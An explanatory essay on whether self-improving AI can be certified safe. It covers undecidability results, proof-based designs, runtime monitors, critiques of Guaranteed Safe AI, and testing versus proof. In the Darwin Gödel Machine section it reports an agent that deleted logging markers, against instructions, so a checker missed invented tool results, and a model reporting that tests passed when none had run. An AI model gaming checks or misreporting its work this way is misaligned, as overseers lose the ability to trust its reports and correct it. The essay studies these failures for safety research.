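Two papers from 2026 claim to prove that nobody can reliably certify a system that improves itself. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a gate that must always reach a decision on whether to replace a program p with a program q. Each program has a true score, which may be impossible to calculate. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only real improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them. They prove that no gate can be both.

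The proof uses the same trick as Turing's proof about the halting problem. Let a program score 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Write q so that it runs the gate on the pair p and q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts q and 1 if the gate rejects it. So if the gate accepts q, q is no improvement on p, and if the gate rejects q, q is an improvement.

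Weakening the requirement doesn't help. Suppose a search program only has to find an improvement in a list of proposals when the list contains one, and may read the code that generates the list. Moser and colleagues construct a generator that offers one interesting program, q, and endless copies of p. This q outputs 0 if the search program chooses it and 1 otherwise, so the search program fails either way. Gates that make random choices also fail if they must be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case.

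None of this rules out a gate that may reject good programs. Moser and colleagues state that a gate which accepts only updates with a proof of improvement, in a fixed sound proof system, never accepts a bad one. They also show that such a gate must miss some improvements. A computer can list everything the gate would ever accept by generating all possible proofs one after another, but it cannot list all the true improvements, because many of them improve on programs that never stop, and a complete list would reveal which programs those are. The gate must miss infinitely many improvements, since otherwise someone could complete the list by adding the missing ones by hand.

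Steinhardt was willing to accept this kind of loss in 2013. The theorem does not settle whether he was right, because it does not show whether people would want any of the missed improvements.

The paper also shows how a gate can choose correctly by its own measure at every step and still let a system get worse. If the gate scores programs only on what they do within a time limit, it can test a finite number of proposals and choose correctly by that score. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast at one task but causes it to fail at another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend that designers occasionally repeat the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

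The paper is a preprint with no journal or conference listed, but the mathematics is fairly secure. Its methods are classical, as the researchers emphasise, and they have published a Lean version of the three main theorems that anyone can check. They acknowledge that the result about gates is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that an algorithm can certify that a system will remain safe only if the system's behaviour has stopped changing. He concludes that no truly general AI could have such a certificate. This paper is also a preprint with no named journal or conference, and it has a single author.

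Its central theorem concerns a fixed procedure that turns each program into its next version. Under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version has the same safety status, safe or unsafe, as the current one. This correctly applies Rice's theorem. But Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can predict whether a program *already known to be safe* will stay safe. That does not follow, because the difficulty may lie entirely in finding out whether the program is safe now.

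The conclusion is true of some ways of changing a program and false of others. It is false in his own example, where a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the next version keeps only the answer for input 0. If the present version is safe, the next one is unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. But suppose that the next version, whatever its input, searches for a number to which the present version answers 0, and gives an answer only if it finds one. Even if we know that the present version always answers, no algorithm can decide in every case whether this search will succeed, and so whether the next version is safe.

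In particular, it does not apply to a system that limits its own changes. The water controller can keep changing its behaviour indefinitely, and the tank will never overflow as long as a gate enforces the flow rule. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem does not apply if designers allow only a small set of modifications, though he thinks this sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. He also objects that proof-carrying code will block safe actions whose proofs are too complicated. This objection, like Moser and colleagues' result, concerns missed opportunities and gives no reason to think that the gate would accept something unsafe.

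Two further theorems are less relevant to proof checking than they appear. The first is that any adequate supervisor of an AI must be as powerful as the system it supervises, so using another AI as the supervisor only moves the problem to that AI. A proof checker can be less powerful, because someone else has found the proof. The second is that a system can always fool a verifier that looks at finitely many examples of its behaviour, by behaving well on those examples and badly elsewhere. This applies to testing but not to proof checking, which does not rely on examples.

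## What would have to be proved about a program that acts in the world?

Trusting a successor's reasoning and knowing what its actions will do are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. Suppose a parent could get around the Löbian obstacle and infer that whatever its child proves is true. Suppose also that the child controls a car's brakes and has proved that the car always stops in time if the tyres grip the road with at least a certain strength. The parent could accept this theorem and the car could still crash on ice, because the theorem does not cover roads where the tyres grip less. Conversely, a parent with a perfect model of every road still could not use the direct argument to approve a child that relies on the parent's own proof system.

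Both problems appear in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. It treats the Löbian obstacle as a long-term problem for systems that modify themselves, and leaves open whether anyone can overcome it and whether other verification methods of similar strength would have similar problems.

The other problem already affects ordinary robots. Traditional software is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed, known model of the machine that runs it. A robot's designers know its surroundings only in part, so a theorem about it has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". A verified robot can do harm because φ is false or because ψ is not what people wanted. The survey takes an example of a badly chosen ψ from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A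 robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its container, will dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. Nobody can prove that a specification is right, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with.

### A proof about braking

A car travels at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle d metres ahead. Full braking lowers its speed by μg every second, where g is 9.8 and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the tyres grip the road. The car then needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop.

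The braking program makes decisions at separate moments, while the car moves continuously. Engineers call this combination a hybrid system and verify it by reasoning about the equations of motion together with the code. Suppose the program checks the distance d ten times a second. It lets the car continue at the same speed if d is at least v²/(2μg) + v/10, and otherwise brakes fully until the car stops. Like the proof about the summing loop, the proof uses an invariant, which here is that d is never less than v²/(2μg). We assume that this is true at the start.

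1. If the program does not brake, the car covers v/10 metres before the next check. The distance left is still at least v²/(2μg).
2. While the car brakes, d shrinks by v metres per second. Since v falls by μg every second, v²/(2μg) shrinks at exactly the same rate, so the invariant stays true.
3. The stopping distance is never negative, so d is never negative either. The car does not reach the obstacle before it stops.

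The program's designers set μ to 0.7, which is typical of a dry road. The table gives the stopping distance from 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

| Road | Friction μ | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 29 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 51 m |
| Icy | 0.1 | 204 m |

At this speed the program starts to brake about 30 metres from the obstacle. On ice, the car hits it at more than 65 km/h. The proof is still valid and the program has done what its designers verified, so no error message appears.

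The designers could instead prove something about the program's beliefs. If the program estimates μ from its sensors and stores the estimate, they can prove that it brakes whenever the stored values of μ, v and d require it. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* suggests this kind of proof as a practical one, since it avoids modelling the real environment. The proof holds on every road because it is only about the code, and it rules out a program that detects ice and drives on regardless. But a program that always believes μ to be 0.7 would also pass, because the proof doesn't establish that the program's beliefs match the road.

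The designers could also assume only that μ is at least 0.1. The model is then an over-approximation that includes icy roads as well as dry ones, and the same proof still works. But a car travelling at 72 km/h would have to start braking more than 200 metres from an obstacle, even in summer. A driver who can see only 30 metres ahead could not go faster than about 27 km/h.

A runtime monitor can avoid this choice by comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings while the system runs. On ice the car can slow by at most about 1 metre per second each second, against almost 7 on a dry road, so the monitor can detect the difference as soon as the car brakes hard. If the car first brakes hard in an emergency, the monitor detects the ice about 170 metres too late. The monitor therefore needs earlier evidence, such as the temperature or wheels that slip under light braking, and the car needs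 a cautious driving mode to fall back on. Someone also has to show that the evidence will arrive in time, which is another claim about roads.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to advanced AI through a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification, stated in the terms of that model, describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, relative to the model, the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

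They rank the ways of building each part by how much safety each would give. The ranking for world models starts with having no model, then rises through simulators that nobody can interpret, models that experts have audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physics. The top level also has no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Ordinary proofs about sorting programs are close to that level. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for people to read, and only the top three of eleven levels count as strong guarantees.

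The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks only its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable model of the environment may be much easier to obtain than a readable AI. The rules of chess, for example, are far simpler than any program that plays chess well.

People are the hardest part of most environments to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable. They suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for each. For the car, the list could include a pedestrian stepping off the pavement into the road at any moment. The model no longer has to predict what anyone will do, but the more behaviours the list includes, the more slowly the car has to drive.

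They also give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the car takes ten steps a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safety is still above 96% after an hour, or 36,000 steps, but below 3% after a hundred hours. The formula gives only a lower limit, so the car may be much safer than that. The verifier cannot supply ε, which has to come from experience with the model.

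Specifications get harder to write as tasks become more general. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who receives it. A specification could avoid these facts by forbidding only advice that the chatbot *believes* is harmful, but then someone has to read its beliefs out of a neural network. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm can stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

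Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. Nobody can define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car does not touch a pedestrian" is fairly easy to state. The proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera misses a pedestrian.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly which dangers are likely and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage when a regulator can look at the number 0.7 and ask about winter. The advantage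 is smaller if the model is a large neural network in which nobody can find the number.

They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. A safety proof needs a model that covers every action the AI might take, which is more than an AI needs to carry out one harmful plan.

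### Hardware that demands proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call mathematical proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They want computer chips that run only proof-carrying code, and drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories that will not operate without a proof of safety. "Provable contracts", built into tamper-resistant hardware, would check each action against a formal rule, and "meta-contracts" would govern changes to the rules, much as each level of Amin's tower governs the one below.

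They do not expect the deployed programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI systems would extract these and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best. He agrees that today's verification tools cannot handle a network's parameters, even in a model with only a few billion.

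Their argument that no other path exists starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They note that even the largest computer has finitely many states, and conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. The reasoning is sound for a computer whose workings the axioms describe completely. For the outside world, a missing proof means only that the axioms allow a violation, and they may omit a fact that makes it impossible in reality. Even where a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find.

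### Mars landers and DNA

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson criticises both proposals by comparing them with what verification achieves today. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that the code was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

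DNA synthesis is his main example of a world too complex to model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022 a leading research group simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. Simulating a body would also require data about its starting point, and scientists at Google needed years and 1.4 petabytes of storage to map a millionth of a human brain.

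A reader who commented on Dickson's essay objected that he was criticising a task nobody had proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and a machine can compare each order with a list without simulating a person. But the proposals also include the harder task. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine design software that refuses any molecule not provably safe for humans, and another example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. The reader is right that checking a list is feasible, but as Dickson says, it would not stop a new virus.

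Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden back door or faulty transistor. Tegmark and Omohundro rely on devices that erase their cryptographic keys when they detect tampering, but they list a provable model of tamper detection as an open problem.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be inexact as long as it is a sound over-approximation, and that such a model also needs less data about the starting point. This answers Dickson's demand for complete simulations, since the car's designers needed only a lower bound on μ, not its exact value. Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment on Dickson's essay that a specification may allow a small probability of harm, so the approach doesn't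 depend on a failure rate of zero.

Ammann's example of a simple model that works is less convincing. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that modelled the bat's soft rubber as three extra springs, and the robot could then beat some human players. This shows that a crude model can be good enough to win some matches, but a guarantee requires more, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error.

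In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one of her critics called it "risible" to claim that sound and informative models of this kind are feasible. The same critic thought runtime monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the braking proof's guarantee depends on the road gripping well enough, and a monitor can check whether it does. Another reader asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The method used for the pedestrian helps little here, because a model in which a person might believe anything after any message would be sound, but no message could pass the check.

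Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, a design that eases some of these demands. An advanced controller that nobody understands operates the system, with a simple baseline controller as a backup. Before each action, a checker confirms that the baseline controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards, so the checker only has to look a few steps ahead. The braking rule already works this way. A neural network could drive the car as long as full braking would still stop it in time after the next tenth of a second. But a baseline controller cannot undo some actions, such as releasing a virus or publishing a program.

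### What has been built since 2024

David Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was an unusually direct test of the proposal. ARIA backed it with £59 million. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that uses scientific world models and proofs to limit the risks of other AI systems. One group of teams would create the languages and tools for models and proofs, another would train AI systems to build models and verifiable controllers, and a third would apply the results to real industries.

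According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams were to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages that can express several kinds of uncertainty and support sound over-approximation. Others would use these languages to write world models.

In late 2025 the agency stopped choosing a team for the second phase of the machine-learning work. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that he had come to expect general progress in AI models to produce many of the necessary capabilities soon. The programme put more effort into its tools instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also moved the main focus of the applications from physical systems to cybersecurity in 2026. For that work, the agency has an open call for teams that combine security engineering with formal methods and AI assistance.

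Dalrymple's forecast fits the rapid improvement in machine-written proofs that Yao and others measured. Dickson had already conceded that AI would probably help with writing proofs. His main objections were about models and specifications of the physical world. Software security largely avoids them, since a program's environment is mostly other programs, and a rule such as "nobody logs in without valid credentials" is easy to state. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised thesis that the original aim was to show frontier AI delivering economic value in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The change of focus makes useful results more likely, but the programme will provide less evidence about whether anyone can model a hospital or a power grid well enough.

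### Successors with different concepts

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all of a system's future effects that matter to the specification. If the system can build successors, those effects include the successors' actions. If a verifier has to approve every output of every successor, there is no need to predict those actions, but the verifier is then a fixed gate, with the advantages and disadvantages of one.

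A fixed gate also needs a specification that keeps its meaning when a successor describes the world in new terms. Suppose the warehouse program must always keep at least 100 boxes of a certain medicine, which it counts by product code. Its successor has learned more chemistry and tracks the active ingredient and each box's storage temperature, but its model has no variable for the number of boxes. Heat then spoils a delivery one summer.

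To apply the old rule, the gate needs a translation from the successor's description into the parent's. CompCert's developers could prove that a similar relation held because all the languages involved had formal definitions. In the warehouse, two translations are plausible. If the rule is about boxes, it is satisfied, but if it is about usable doses, the medicine has run out. The two counts always agreed until a delivery spoiled, so the warehouse's records fit both translations. A proof can show that the successor obeys the rule under a given translation, but not which translation its designers meant.

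In the worst case, nothing in the new description corresponds to the old term. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* calls this an ontological crisis and imagines an AI whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven. The AI encourages compassion and church attendance until it works out a complete science of human beings and finds that there are no souls. The survey asks whether "the meaningfulness of human life" might also turn out to be undefined.

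Even the concepts of physics can change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues would also require the system to stay within conditions where today's theories are known to be accurate. This protects predictions better than it protects concepts. Relativity changed what physicists mean by mass and time, but the predicted stopping distance of a car stayed the same to many decimal places. A word like "harm" is not tied to numerical results that a later theory would have to reproduce.

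Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. For a line of successors, each renewal would be a chance to restate the specification in the latest system's terms. Someone would then have to read the warehouse program's new model and decide which of its states count as running out of medicine.

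## How far can testing replace proof for self-improving systems?

Even a verified braking program depends on knowing how well tyres grip on ice, which can only be learned by observation. Some critics of MIRI's approach thought observation could also replace proof. In their view, a program doesn't have to prove anything about its successors, because it can try them out and keep the ones that work.

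### Running the successor in simulation

In the comments on *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*, one reader complained that Yudkowsky had assumed, without showing it, that self-modifying agents must overcome the Löbian obstacle. The reader preferred GOLEM, an outer shell designed by Ben Goertzel that can fit around many kinds of AI system and evaluates possible successors in simulation. Goertzel argued informally that such a system might keep its original goals while becoming far more intelligent. The reader thought logical analysis could help to find situations in which the old and new programs behave differently. If the analysis failed, the program could sample situations at random.

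Löb's theorem does not rule out testing. In the register puzzle, the parent could not prove that a proof-searching child would never write a wrong pair. But it could run the child on a copy of the puzzle and check for itself that the child's answer, 2 and 6, has the right sum and product.

One reader compared MIRI to the American engineers who, in a popular legend, spent a fortune on a pen that works in space while the Russians used a pencil. Someone replied that a pencil could start a fire in a spacecraft.

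The register puzzle is easy to simulate because the child will later face the same puzzle. A warehouse program would have to simulate a year of customers and suppliers, and its tests would be only as good as that simulation. If the successor will build successors of its own, the simulation must include those too, with whatever computing power they will have. Fallenstein asked how statistical methods could help check a distant descendant that runs on entire solar systems of computing hardware. One example, which nobody can test today, is whether it would avoid running simulations that happened to contain suffering beings.

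### The arithmetic of a long chain

Steinhardt pointed out that people predict themselves and others fairly well without formal logic. Fallenstein replied that informal reasoning cannot give enough confidence for a long chain of modifications. In MIRI's interview she spoke of billions of rewrites, but even a million would require very high confidence in each one.

If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance that n steps all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a million, the chance that a million steps all succeed is about 0.37.

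Testers can estimate the failure rate p by counting failures in independent trials. The probability of seeing no failures in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N ≈ 3/p. About 3/p trials without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence.

| Chance of failure per step | Chance that a million independent steps all succeed | Failure-free trials needed to show a rate this low |
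|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.37 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.99 | 300 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.999 | 3 billion |

A trial here means making a modification and following it long enough for any harm to appear. Three billion such trials might be possible for a sorting routine, but not for a new planner whose mistakes take a year to show.

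Short chains of modifications require much less testing. A chain of 80 has a 99% chance of succeeding throughout if each modification has about a one in 8,000 chance of failing. Testers could show that the failure rate is this low with roughly 24,000 trials without a failure.

### Shared failures and repairs

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that no failure can be repaired. Both assumptions are doubtful.

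Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a program's method of choosing modifications has a certain flaw. With the flaw, each modification fails with a probability of one in a thousand, and without it none fails. Any single step then has a one in a million chance of failing. But a million steps all succeed with a probability of 0.999, compared with 0.37 if failures were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the rare case of a flawed method. Testing also takes fewer trials, since about 3,000 will reveal the flaw, if it exists, with 95% probability.

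MIRI's case for formal proof used the same idea. Its researchers wanted to avoid adding a separate chance of disaster with every modification. If the proof checker is correct, the millionth proof is as reliable as the first. The researchers did not claim that proofs give certainty, since the axioms might be false or the checker might have a bug.

Shared causes can also make tests misleading. A flaw that appears only once the system is much more capable would not show up in three million earlier trials. In a discussion of Steinhardt's ideas, one commenter objected that a guarantee from statistical testing fails as soon as the system enters a situation unlike those it was tested in. Self-improvement makes this likely, because a more capable program will do things that its predecessors never tried.

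Small losses can also add up without any single step failing. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output gradually lose the variety of the original data. If testers compare each version only with the one before and cannot detect a loss of less than half a percentage point, twenty versions could lose almost ten points without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the total loss.

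The odds improve if faults can be repaired. Steinhardt remarked that people keep making good predictions after bad ones, and that an agent which a single wrong prediction could ruin would probably not last long anyway. Suppose one modification in a million introduces a fault, and a later check finds and reverses 999 faults in a thousand. The probability that a million modifications leave no lasting fault is then about 0.999. But if one fault in ten disables the check itself, the probability drops to about 0.90. Even a very good check adds little protection against faults in the checking code, and Fallenstein thought a good track record was not enough for that part of the system.

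### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, rewrites itself only when it has proved that switching to the new code now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search for other rewrites. It runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a search for such proofs, which use axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and its goal. Because a continued search might find something better, each proof has to take later rewrites into account. The machine therefore needs no separate procedure for judging changes to how it improves itself.

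Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that without restrictive assumptions it is impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system is beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool seems likely to help a coding agent, but it might confuse the agent if it was designed for a different set-up. Whether it helps depends on how the underlying language model responds, and no known axioms describe that in a usable way. This is a good argument against requiring proofs of benefit, but a weaker one against requiring proofs of safety, which can be about much simpler facts, such as whether the new code still passes every action through a filter.

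The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) replaces the proof with tests on programming tasks. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can change its own Python code, including its tools and instructions, but not the language model. Each round has four steps:

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
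2. The parent's test records go to a language model, which proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds this feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The DGM tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On one of the benchmarks, the strongest agents face another 140.

A child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A Gödel machine would have had to prove in advance that accepting these lower scores was worthwhile, while the DGM keeps many branches and tests which ones lead to better agents.

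Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the search with one part removed.

| Search | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
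| DGM that always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| DGM in which the starting agent writes all changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| DGM without an archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent wrote all the changes, the score on SWE-bench Verified still rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 for the full system. Self-improvement in the strict sense, in which better agents write better changes, therefore accounts for a substantial share of the gain, about 11 points. Because one run takes about two weeks, evidence on how much the result varies is limited. It comes mainly from three repeated runs on Polyglot, which gave similar scores.

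Only 51.3% of the agents that the DGM generated on SWE-bench Verified could still edit code. At that rate, a system that had to keep every change would still work after ten changes only about once in 800 attempts. The DGM still works despite this failure rate because a quick test catches the broken agents, and they are not developed further. The long-chain argument applies to failures that people notice too late or cannot undo.

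The Polyglot results also show how selection inflates a score. The improvement was 24 points on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, from 14.2% to 30.7%. This is most likely because picking the highest-scoring of many agents partly selects for luck. The remaining improvement is real, and part of it carries over to other tasks. The best agent selected on SWE-bench Verified, rather than on Polyglot, scored 28.9% on the full Polyglot benchmark.

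Improvements did not always carry over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench Verified agent scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the Polyglot agent, which the search had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, gained only about one point with either of two Claude models.

### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to stop a language model from inventing tool results. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

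The researchers had the program add markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. When the model invented a tool result, it tended to copy these markers, so a checking function could search for them in the model's own text. Agents earned up to 2 points for using real tools and not inventing results.

After 150 rounds, one agent had scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another had scored a perfect 2.0 after two modifications to the starting agent, but its model could still invent results. This agent had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the checking function found nothing. The agents could not see the checking function while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the function was visible to them.

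A proof requirement could have blocked this change. "Every tool call writes a marker to the log" is a claim about a few lines of code, much like the flow rule for the water tank. But the proof would not show that markers measure invented results well, and an agent might find another way to raise the score without solving the problem.

The experimenters caught the cheating by reading the agent's code. They also ran every agent in a sandbox with a time limit and kept a record of all changes. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour, but warned that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, self-improvement could worsen a system's faults over successive generations.

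The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

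This does not invalidate the DGM's result, because the starting agent and the improved one used the same language model, so anything the model had memorised from training was available to both. But a self-improving system that optimises for a faulty test can also learn behaviour that the test rewards only because of its faults.

### What later systems test

Researchers have since changed both what these systems may modify and how they judge the results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants do, not by its own result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal. This score is closer to what a builder wants to know about a successor, but it can count only descendants the search has already produced.

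The DGM has fixed rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators change along with the agents, in separate periods so that the standard stays stable for a while. If the standard changes, a higher score in a later period may come from a different test rather than a better agent.

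Tests from outside the system still matter. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that models which criticise and revise their own answers soon stop improving. Without correct answers to check against, their revisions often make the answers worse. The review also concludes that no deployed system has convincingly shown open-ended improvement in its own ability to improve.

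### Tests that limit the total error

Designers can limit the total risk from a long series of tests by giving each test a share of a fixed budget. Suppose they call a version bad if it makes a serious error, such as deleting a user's files, in more than one task in a thousand, and they accept a 1% chance of ever approving a bad version. They can then allow the kth proposed version a risk of 1% divided by k(k + 1). The first gets half of the budget, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than 1%, however many versions follow.

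Each proposal must complete enough tasks without a serious error that a bad version would have no more than its allotted chance of passing. The first proposal must complete about 5,300 tasks and the millionth about 32,000, so the number required grows surprisingly slowly as the series gets longer. The limit on the overall chance of accepting a bad version holds even if failures have common causes, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances.

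The method must count rejected proposals as well as accepted ones, since otherwise a program could keep trying until a bad version passed by chance. Each test must use new tasks, so that the program cannot adapt its proposals to them, and the tasks must resemble those the program will face in use. Testing the DGM's 80 proposals this way would take about 920,000 new tasks, while SWE-bench Verified has 500.

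The budget limits only the risk of misjudging a version, so a correctly approved version may still do harm by making a serious error once in a thousand tasks. Reducing the tolerated error rate to one in a billion would require a million times as many test tasks.

Steinhardt proposed another way to limit the total risk, using martingales. Fallenstein illustrated it with a score for a system's quality that runs from 0 (disaster) to 1. If the score never falls on average from one step to the next, a system that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0.

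Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the goal, since it doesn't tell designers how to keep the score from falling. Steinhardt answered that the restatement suggests a method. Designers could define a quantity that combines the present danger with how much the system still has to learn about the world and what people want. They would permit only actions not expected to increase it. The system could take a small risk if it would learn enough to avoid larger ones later.

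This approach uses probabilities but does not replace proof with testing. Steinhardt's paper on verifying systems with random behaviour combined martingale methods with optimisation techniques to prove bounds, and such bounds require a model of how the system behaves.

### Self-improvement at the laboratories in 2026

In the 2013 thread, a commenter speaking for MIRI said that strongly self-modifying systems were at least 15 years away, and probably more. The DGM appeared 12 years later, but it changed only the code around a fixed language model.

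AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

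OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The companies reported all these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the 26%. Model-written code can also be anything from a routine correction to a new training method, so the share of code a model writes is a poor measure of how far it designs its successor. In an independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

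The checks the companies describe rely on testing and human judgement. People still supervise the work and step in when agents get stuck. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), from Help Net Security, reports that more than half of the successful OpenAI agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Tests can also stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved its planned GPT-6.1 Astra model after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

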